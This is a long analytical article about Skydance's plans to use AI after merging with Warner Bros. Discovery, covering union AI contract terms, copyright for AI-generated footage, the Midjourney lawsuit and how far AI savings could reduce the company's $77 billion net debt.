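Ellison's assurance could therefore be literally true even if fewer artists had work. If AI let seven artists do the work of ten, it would not have taken over any artist's whole job, but three would have nothing to do. To keep all ten busy, the studio would have to order more work and give up the saving on wages. In the earlier example, AI saved Skydance $180 million a year on film effects. If 80% of that were wages and an artist cost $120,000 a year, the wage saving would equal a year's work for 1,200 artists.

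Ellison would presumably answer that cheaper films lead to more films. That could protect jobs, but the 30 films a year that Skydance has already promised regulators can't count as extra work created by AI.

### How artists and unions responded

No known union statement directly answers Ellison's remarks of 9 November, perhaps partly because the unions had negotiated new AI terms with the studios only months before. In his report on the call, Lang asked what would happen to the people now doing the work if studios could make the same content faster and more cheaply.

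The December report of 8,000 job cuts drew a sharper response. Common Dreams' *As Critics Predicted, Massive Layoffs Incoming After Paramount-Warner Bros. Megamerger* (2026) quoted a screenwriter who joked that the news belonged in a quiz-show category for things everybody had warned about. The joke was about the merger, and the critics who opposed it in the spring were also mostly worried about consolidation.

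### The AI rules for writers

Hollywood's unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the major studios. Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) ratified their latest contract in April 2026, with 90.38% in favour, according to WGA (2026). The contract runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps the AI terms that writers won after their 2023 strike.

Under those terms, AI cannot be a writer, and text it generates cannot count as source material. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft to improve, but it must disclose where the draft came from, and the draft cannot reduce the writer's pay or credit. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* notes that the studio can't force a writer to use it.

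The 2026 contract newly requires a studio to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train AI, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. The writers also wanted to be paid for this use, but the studios refused, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

This rule may not apply to the tools that Skydance is developing itself. The company would have to tell the guild if it sold a developer the right to train on its scripts, but training its own model on scripts it already owned would arguably not count as licensing them. The guild has reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

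### The AI rules for actors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has a contract from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Screen Daily reported that members approved it with 91.4% of the vote.

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. Since 2023, a studio has needed the performer's consent to use one in new scenes, and has had to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the studio made the replica with the actor's participation, it generally pays for the days the actor would have worked. If it made the replica from old footage, it has to negotiate a fee. Studios can't use replicas of extras to avoid hiring the minimum number of real extras.

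A synthetic performer is an invented person who isn't a copy of anyone in particular. The 2023 contract required studios to notify the union and bargain before using one in place of an actor. The new contract adds a statement that studios do not intend to put synthetic performers in human roles unless doing so brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

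A statement of intent is weaker than a ban, but RedShark News describes the term more strictly, as a requirement that producers demonstrate the added value, and reports that the contract includes an arbitration clause. Union leaders expect the requirement and the clause together to limit synthetic performers to rare cases. Whether they do depends largely on whether an arbitrator would accept a lower wage bill as "value". The reference to value for the film suggests that saving money would not be enough, but a producer could reply that the film would not be made at the higher price. Ellison makes a very similar argument about *The Terminator*.

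### Directors, crews and people outside the contracts

Directors have the right to consultation and control over generated footage. Crews have weaker protection. Their main union, IATSE, agreed in 2024 to let employers require staff to use AI. Employers must consult the union about new systems and can't make crew members write prompts in a way that displaces other members. The Animation Guild, an IATSE branch that covers artists at Warner Bros. Animation and Nickelodeon, also won notice and consultation but no right to refuse AI work. Both contracts expire on 31 July 2027, in the first full year of Skydance's savings plan, so these unions can seek stronger protections much sooner than writers and actors can.

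The table applies the contracts to the uses that Ellison and his executives have described or that his plan would involve.

| Use of AI | What the union contracts require |
|---|---|
| Generating a draft script | Disclosure to any writer who works on it, with no AI credit |
| Making rough test versions with synthetic voices | Consent to copy a real actor's voice; the rules for invented voices in unreleased material are less clear |
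| Filling out a crowd | The usual minimum number of real extras |
| Creating a digital double of an actor | Consent and, in most cases, pay |
| Casting an invented performer | "Significant additional value" to the film, plus notice and bargaining |
| Generating backgrounds or removing wires | Consultation with the director on creative uses; consultation with the union if its members do the work |
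| Changing an actor's voice or lips for a foreign-language version | No further consent under the 2023 actors' contract |
| Programming, paying bills and recommending shows | Nothing in the writers', actors' or directors' contracts |

Office work, programming and routine effects are the least restricted uses of AI and also the most likely to save money soon. Actors have strong protection against copying, but replacing a well-known actor was never a likely way for Skydance to save money.

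Many effects artists have no union contract. The outside companies that studios hire are often in Canada, Britain or India, and a US crew contract does not cover their employees. If an effects company in Vancouver makes a replica of an actor for a Warner Bros. film, the actors' contract still requires the studio to get the actor's consent, but the artist who builds the replica has no comparable right to object to a tool that halves the work.

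State law fills a small part of the gap. Since January 2025, California has refused to enforce some vague contract clauses that give away the rights to a performer's digital replica, if neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. The law applies to non-union performers too, but it doesn't help artists whose jobs disappear.

### What US copyright protects in a generated film

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a creative work. US law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made alone, and a federal appeals court rejected his claim in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A studio can own the copyright in its employees' work, but a person must still have created that work.

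Few studio films would be entirely machine-made, so the harder question is how copyright applies to a mixture of human and AI work. The US Copyright Office set out its approach in the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For each element, it considers whether a person determined the expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds rather than the underlying idea. It concluded that, with current tools, a written prompt doesn't give the user enough control over that expression. Effort alone doesn't change this. Jason Allen said he had written at least 624 prompts to make one image, but the office refused to register it in 2023 because he would not disclaim the generated parts.

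People can still get copyright protection for work they make with AI. If an artist draws a monster and uses AI to animate it, copyright covers the parts of the drawing that remain recognisable. If an editor cuts generated shots into a sequence, their selection and order can qualify. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly chosen areas and used AI to fill them in. The registration covered his selection and arrangement of the pieces, but not the individual pieces.

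Using AI to remove a wire or smooth an edge does not affect the copyright in the surrounding footage, but the studio has to disclose larger AI-generated elements when it registers the film. Knowingly omitting them could put the registration at risk, and a US studio needs a registration to sue for infringement of an American film.

Suppose AI generates 150 of a film's 1,500 shots from written prompts, and those shots show a new monster that nobody drew. Anyone who uploads the whole film still infringes copyright, because people wrote the script, filmed the other 1,350 shots and edited the film. But a rival who copies only the monster into a video game might not be infringing. The studio could try to rely on trademark law, which protects names and images that identify a company's products, but audiences may not yet associate a new monster with the studio.

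### Franchises in an age of AI

The monster is a commercial problem for Skydance because its strategy depends on franchises, meaning characters and stories it can reuse. Skydance told shareholders in November that its studios had created about 40 franchises that each took in at least $1 billion over the past 15 years, and that it expected demand for global franchises to keep rising. That expectation makes sense because superhero films become less scarce if anyone can generate a decent one, but only one company can legally sell a new film about Batman.

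Existing characters keep their copyright protection even in generated footage. US courts protect distinctive characters separately from the films they appear in, and an appeals court extended this to the Batmobile in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Skydance may be able to own little of what is new in a generated shot of Batman, but other people still can't freely copy the character.

The law therefore makes prompting safer for sequels than for original films, which have no earlier copyright to rely on. This is awkward for Ellison, who says he wants AI to encourage originality. Skydance can reduce the risk by having people design new characters before any AI tool animates them, so human concept artists would have legal as well as artistic value.

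The copyright in the first Superman comic expires at the end of 2033, and the copyright in Batman's first appearance expires a year later. Other companies will then be able to use those early versions, while Skydance will keep copyright only in what later creators added. Because US copyright requires a human author, Skydance has good reason to make sure that people create the next additions.

### The suit against Midjourney

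Skydance also inherited a lawsuit over WBD characters that other people generate with AI. WBD's studios sued Midjourney, whose AI service makes images and short videos, in federal court in Los Angeles on 4 September 2025. Disney and Universal had filed a similar case there in June.

WBD accused Midjourney of copying its films and comics to train the service, and of giving subscribers pictures of Superman, Batman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo. According to the complaint, even a request for a "classic comic book superhero battle" produced DC characters the user had not named. WBD asked the court to stop the infringement and award up to $150,000 for each work, the legal maximum for deliberate infringement. There is no known judgment or settlement, so the case appears to be still open. Skydance now controls the companies that brought it.

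Midjourney's main defence is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them, although the judge in Anthropic's case excluded the pirated copies it had kept in a library. Those rulings help Midjourney defend its training, but the authors had not shown in either case that the models gave users substantial copies of their books. WBD filled its complaint with pictures of its characters that Midjourney had generated, so a court could accept the training and still find that the pictures infringe.

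In its answer to Disney and Universal's lawsuit, Midjourney said that many people at those studios used its service. Skydance has a similar conflict of interest. It wants strong rights over Batman, but it also wants cheap production tools, which developers may have trained on other people's films. A broad victory over Midjourney could raise the price of those tools or expose their makers to lawsuits, while a defeat would keep them cheap but make it harder to stop others from generating new stories about Skydance's characters. The company would gain most from a narrow ruling that allowed training but held AI companies responsible for recognisable characters in the output.

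### Licensing films and characters to AI companies

Skydance has no known deal to license its films or characters to an AI developer, but other studios have made such deals. In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, gave the AI company Runway access to its library to train a model for Lionsgate's own use. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let users of OpenAI's video service, Sora, generate more than 200 of its characters, and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

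A deal like Lionsgate's would suit Ellison's plans for production tools, and one like Disney's would suit the fan-made *Star Trek* scenes he imagined in August. Neither would be certain to work. A year after the Lionsgate deal, an unnamed source told TheWrap that the studio's library was too small to build a model from, and that even Disney's would be too small. Skydance's 15,000 films might therefore be more useful for adapting an existing model to a particular style or character than for training a new one.

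## Debt, cash flow and what AI would have to deliver

After buying WBD, Skydance owed $87 billion and held about $10 billion in cash, so its net debt was about $77 billion. It has promised to reduce net leverage to 3.0 by the end of 2029. AI could help by raising profit or saving cash, but even large savings look small next to this debt. In the earlier example, AI might save $180 million a year on film effects, which is about 0.2% of net debt.

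### Why the published debt totals differ

The "nearly $80 billion" in many reports is net debt. *Elon Musk invests about $1bn in David Ellison's Skydance* (Dina, 2026) calls it simply debt, so it seems to conflict with the $87 billion. Before the merger, Paramount expected the combined company to have about $79 billion in net debt, as Matt Tracy of Reuters reported in March 2026.

Lower totals cover only the borrowing for the purchase. Bloomberg's *Paramount’s $57.5 Billion of Warner Debt to Mix Junk, High Grade* (2026) gave that figure in its headline on the day the companies signed, while the companies cited $54 billion in lender commitments. It is unclear why the figures differ. Banks eventually sold $52 billion of debt to investors, according to Manfredi's *Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026). Paramount already had $14 billion of debt at the end of 2025. Together these make $66 billion,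 so most of the other $21 billion is probably debt that WBD had before the sale.

The $52 billion included $30 billion of investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. (This is another $30 billion Skydance figure unrelated to AI spending.) Another $12.4 billion was junk bonds, which are riskier and pay more interest, and $9.46 billion was loans. Companies rarely combine investment-grade and junk debt, as Bloomberg pointed out. A company with a junk rating can still issue investment-grade debt if it gives those lenders first claim on valuable assets, but that leaves less for its other lenders to recover if it defaults.

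### Earnings, interest and cash

*Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?* (Manfredi, 2026) puts EBITDA in Skydance's plan at $12 billion or more. That figure probably excludes the $6 billion in merger savings, because adding them gives the $18 billion that Ellison projected in Miami. The calculations below therefore treat $12 billion as the companies' yearly EBITDA before merger savings. Net leverage today is then 6.4 ($77 billion ÷ $12 billion). Counting all $6 billion of savings before they are achieved lowers it to 4.3, the ratio that Paramount Skydance gave investors in February.

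Each percentage point of interest on $87 billion costs $870 million a year. Assuming an average rate of 6%, Skydance would pay $5.2 billion a year, or more than 40% of its $12 billion in earnings, before paying tax or making capital investments. It also has to spend a one-off $4 billion to achieve its savings, a cost that adjusted EBITDA excludes. This spending helps explain why the company expects a net cash outflow in 2026.

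In its latest results, Paramount Skydance earned 45 cents a share on its adjusted measure but only 6 cents under standard accounting rules. The lower figure included $89 million of restructuring costs and $98 million of merger-related costs, according to Moadel (2026), in *Skydance Sinks 9% as Warner Bros. Film Slump Overshadows Earnings Beat*. It also included a tax charge and a large gain on financial contracts.

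For the longer term, Skydance told shareholders to expect revenue growth in the mid-single digits, adjusted EBITDA margins in the mid-20s per cent and more than $10 billion in free cash flow by 2030. On $69 billion of revenue, $12 billion of EBITDA is a margin of 17%. If nothing else changed, the merger savings alone would raise EBITDA to $18 billion, a margin of 26%, which would meet the margin target.

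But revenue is also supposed to grow. At 5% a year it would reach about $84 billion in 2030, and a 25% margin on that is $21 billion, which requires another $3 billion of profit. The difficult part is reaching $21 billion. From there, $10 billion of free cash flow is plausible. If Skydance paid $3.6 billion in interest, $4 billion in tax and $1.5 billion for capital investment, and spent $1.5 billion more on content than it expensed that year, it would have $10.4 billion left.

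### What it takes to reach a ratio of 3.0

At a ratio of 3.0, each lasting $1 billion of yearly earnings supports $3 billion of debt. Skydance's $12 billion supports $36 billion, so the company is $41 billion over the limit:

$77 billion − (3 × $12 billion) = $41 billion

The $6 billion of merger savings would support another $18 billion of debt. The company has to cover the remaining $23 billion by repaying debt or increasing profit in other ways.

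On the company's schedule, the savings should also bring in cash before the deadline, about $900 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028. If they then rise steadily to the full rate of $6 billion a year by the end of 2029, they would bring in another $5.1 billion that year. The three-year total would be $9 billion, or $5 billion after the one-off cost and before tax.

The table shows one way to close the gap, assuming that growth adds $2 billion to yearly earnings by 2029.

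| Source | Part of the $41 billion gap |
|---|---|
| $6 billion of lasting yearly savings × 3 | $18 billion |
| Cash from those savings by the end of 2029, minus the $4 billion cost | $5 billion |
| $2 billion of growth in yearly EBITDA × 3 | $6 billion |
| Debt repaid with other cash from the business | $12 billion |

In this version, Skydance ends 2029 with EBITDA of $20 billion and net debt of $60 billion, having repaid $17 billion. Skydance expects little or no spare cash before 2028, so it would repay nearly all of the $17 billion in 2028 and 2029. The next table shows how the repayment depends on earnings.

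| EBITDA in 2029 | Net debt allowed at 3.0 | Repayment needed | Average for 2028 and 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | $48 billion | $29 billion | $14.5 billion a year |
| $18 billion | $54 billion | $23 billion | $11.5 billion a year |
| $20 billion | $60 billion | $17 billion | $8.5 billion a year |
| $22 billion | $66 billion | $11 billion | $5.5 billion a year |

Even the $20 billion case requires $8.5 billion a year well before 2030, when Skydance expects to pass $10 billion. Any outflow in late 2026 would add to the amount needed. The amount also depends on how the ratio is defined. Skydance can count $5.1 billion of savings if it uses what it saved during 2029, or all $6 billion if it uses the yearly rate at the end of 2029. The $0.9 billion difference supports $2.7 billion of debt.

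### How much of this AI could supply

The table shows how much AI would contribute to closing the $41 billion gap under the earlier low and high estimates, which put AI's share of the merger savings at $250 million and $1.6 billion a year. The high case also includes $270 million a year from cheaper effects in films and series.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Debt supported by AI's part of the merger savings | $750 million | $4.8 billion |
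| Cash from those savings by the end of 2029, before tax and the cost of the tools | $380 million | $2.4 billion |
| Debt supported by cheaper effects | None | $800 million |
| Total | $1.1 billion | $8 billion |
| Share of the gap | 3% | 20% |

Skydance has already promised to save most of the money in the high estimate. If AI did everything that estimate assumes, it would help the company reach its promised $6 billion in savings, but only the $800 million from cheaper effects would be in addition to that $6 billion.

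AI would have to transform production to close the rest of the gap. Skydance would need about $7.7 billion more in yearly earnings to support the remaining $23 billion of debt at a debt-to-earnings ratio of 3.0. That is roughly a quarter of what it spends on content.

Keeping more subscribers might be worth more than cheaper effects. In the earlier example, fewer cancellations eventually brought Paramount+ an extra $950 million in revenue a year. If two-thirds of that became profit, that profit would support $1.9 billion of debt, and HBO Max has more subscribers than Paramount+. But the gain would take several years to build.

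AI's share of the $10 billion cash target for 2030 would also be modest. After tax at 25%, the low and high estimates of merger savings come to about $190 million and $1.2 billion, or 2% and 12% of the target.

### Spending more on content while repaying debt

At the October launch, The Ankler summed up the co-CEOs' promises as "more content, $6B in cuts and lower leverage". In November, Ellison said that growth and debt reduction are both priorities and that "we strongly believe we can achieve both simultaneously", as Moadel quoted him.

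The argument is reasonable, because leverage falls when earnings rise, even if the company repays no debt. There are also signs of growth. Skydance reported that its streaming revenue rose 15% in the third quarter, calculated as if the companies had already merged, and Paramount was on track to reach the top of its 2026 profit forecast.

Spending on films adds to debt before the films bring in money. Suppose Skydance spends an extra $1 billion on films in 2028 and they bring in $1.3 billion, mostly in 2030. That is a good investment, but at the end of 2029 the company has $1 billion more debt and has received little of the revenue. Executives who have promised to reach a debt ratio by a certain date may be tempted to postpone such films. The settlement with the states limits their ability to do so by requiring 30 films a year, and it also protects some of the most obvious targets for cost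 cuts, according to Atkinson (2026), in *Tick Tick*.

Ellison hopes that AI will make this choice easier by letting the company produce more for the same money. To make 10% more films and series on an unchanged budget, Skydance would have to cut the average cost of each by 9%. The savings on effects estimated earlier, 0.9% of content spending, would pay for only about 1% more.

The decline of traditional television could offset much of what AI saves. Paramount's television revenue fell 7% in the third quarter, with advertising down 8% as viewers cancelled cable packages. If half of the $12 billion in earnings comes from television and that half shrinks by 7% a year, it will have fallen by about $1.2 billion after three years. That would cancel three-quarters of the high estimate for AI's contribution to merger savings. Profit can fall faster than revenue because a channel pays about the same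 for a programme however many people watch it.

### What analysts and rating agencies doubt

Laura Martin of the investment bank Needham worried that the decline of traditional television, which she called a "melting iceberg", would outweigh streaming growth and merger savings combined. According to Atkinson, analysts don't expect the merger to show progress until 2030, a year after the deadline for reducing net leverage.

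The experts who spoke to Manfredi doubted that Skydance could meet its targets without further cost cuts, new share capital or asset sales. An asset sale would close the gap by less than the sale price, because Skydance would also lose the assets' earnings. If it received $10 billion for channels that earn $1.5 billion a year, it would lose earnings that support $4.5 billion of debt, so the sale would close only $5.5 billion of the gap.

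Fitch, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay, cut Paramount's rating to junk in March 2026 and lowered it again when the merger closed. It cited "materially higher leverage", the difficulty of combining the companies and uncertainty about the $6 billion of savings (Manfredi, 2026, *Fitch Downgrades Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery Credit Ratings as Merger Closes*).

S&P Global expected leverage of about 8 at closing and about 4 three years later, as TheWrap's *Paramount Downgraded to Junk Status by Fitch, Put on Negative Credit Watch* reported. S&P's starting figure is higher than 6.4, probably because rating agencies make their own adjustments to debt and earnings. Its forecast for three years later is close to the 4.3 that Skydance would reach with all its savings and no debt repayment. So S&P accepted in March that Skydance might achieve the savings. It disagrees with management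 about the further reduction from roughly 4 to 3.

A low credit rating raises a company's interest costs when it has to replace old loans. If Skydance's average interest rate rose by one percentage point, it would pay an extra $870 million a year, more than three times the low estimate of savings from AI. Bonds usually have fixed rates, so an increase like this would take years to take full effect. Buyers of the merger bonds already had losses when the deal closed, according to Atkinson, which suggests that the next lenders may ask for higher rates.

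Morningstar, an investment research company, took a more favourable view in October. Its analyst Matthew Dolgin thought the merger left Skydance much better placed to compete in streaming and film, but that Skydance had paid too much and its debt was a substantial risk. He still valued the shares at $12 each.

### The share price in October and November

The company's shares fell nearly 3% on their first day of trading under the new name and another 8% on the second, before recovering some of the loss, according to LoGiurato (2026) in *The Skydance Squeeze*. Ellison told sceptics that week, "Give us time, and we'll prove it."

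EconoTimes reported that the shares fell 8.7% to $7.94 on 10 November, the day after the results. Netflix fell about 2% that morning and Disney about 1%, so most of the drop was specific to Skydance. Adjusted earnings for the quarter were more than double what analysts expected. Moadel attributed the fall mainly to the $200 million forecast for weak Warner Bros. films. The forecast covers films already in cinemas and others still to come, so *Dune: Part Three*, due on 18 December, could improve or worsen the result.

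A loss of $200 million would raise net leverage by only about 0.1. But debt magnifies the effect of a change in the business's value on its share price. Suppose investors value the whole business at $100 billion. Subtracting $77 billion of net debt leaves $23 billion for the shares. If a small doubt about future films leads investors to value the business 2% lower, the shares lose the whole $2 billion, or 8.7% of their value.

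Uncertainty about the accounts may have added to the fall in Skydance's shares. Investors were still waiting for a full financial picture of the merged company, according to *Skydance Stock Sinks Over 8% After First Post-Merger Earnings Report* (Manfredi, 2026). The shares fell the day after Ellison predicted a "creative unlock", but there is no sign that his prediction caused the fall.

### Larry Ellison's Oracle shares

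Skydance also depends on AI through the wealth of its main backer. Larry Ellison, whose guarantee supported the WBD purchase, owns about 40% of Oracle, and that stake makes up most of his fortune. Oracle rents computing power to AI developers and has borrowed heavily to build data centres for them. Its shares rose 36% in one day in September 2025 after it announced a surge in cloud contracts, with OpenAI reportedly the largest customer. By mid-December the shares had fallen more than 40%, as investors worried about Oracle's debts and its reliance on OpenAI.

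The purchase is complete and the sellers have been paid, so a fall in Oracle's share price can no longer stop the deal. A fall could still hurt Skydance if the company fell behind on its debt plan, because the Ellison family would be the obvious source of new capital and would have less to invest.

Larry Ellison's personal borrowing adds to this risk, and Atkinson lists it alongside the Oracle stake among investors' concerns. As of 2025, Ellison had pledged about 30% of his Oracle shares as security for personal loans. For example, a $20 billion loan against $50 billion of shares is well secured, but if the share price halves, the shares are worth $25 billion, and the lender may demand more security or sell some of them.

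A slump in demand for AI could therefore make Skydance's backer poorer, and it might also be a sign that the tools were less useful than Ellison had hoped. But these two risks don't always occur together. If competition made AI computing very cheap, Oracle might earn less from its data centres while Skydance paid less to generate a shot of a building collapsing.

### Elon Musk's $1 billion

On 22 October the news site Semafor reported that Elon Musk had invested about $1 billion in Skydance, and CNBC confirmed the amount through its own source. Other investors, including the Skydance board member Laurene Powell Jobs, also invested around the same time, according to Dina. Musk and Larry Ellison are old friends, and Ellison put $1 billion into Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022.

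If Skydance used the whole $1 billion to repay debt, net leverage would fall by less than 0.1. That would help meet the 2029 target as much as $333 million of lasting yearly savings, which is more than the low estimate of AI savings. If Musk instead took over part of the investment the Ellison family had promised, the debt would stay the same.

The investment is not known to include an AI agreement. Musk owns an AI business, but observers have instead discussed a partnership with Starlink, his satellite internet service.

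### The lawsuit to undo the merger

Manfredi reported that the consumers who refiled their antitrust suit on 13 November want a federal court in California to reverse both the WBD purchase and the $8 billion merger that created Paramount Skydance. They first sued to block the WBD purchase before it closed. In their new complaint, they also object to the change of leadership at DC Studios, where Jeremy Latcham is replacing James Gunn and Peter Safran.

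US law allows private plaintiffs to ask a court to make a company sell what it bought. The Supreme Court decided in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that courts can order such a sale even when the federal government did not bring the case, but they very rarely do. In 2021 an appeals court upheld an order for the door manufacturer JELD-WEN to sell a factory it had acquired nine years earlier, after a customer sued. Separating two film studios, two streaming services and $87 billion of debt would be far more complicated, and it gets harder each time Skydance merges another department or computer system.

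Even a narrower court order that made Skydance keep HBO Max and Paramount+ separate would cost the company some of the $1.4 billion it expects to save on technology. If it lost $500 million of those savings a year, it would have to repay another $1.5 billion of debt to reach the same ratio.
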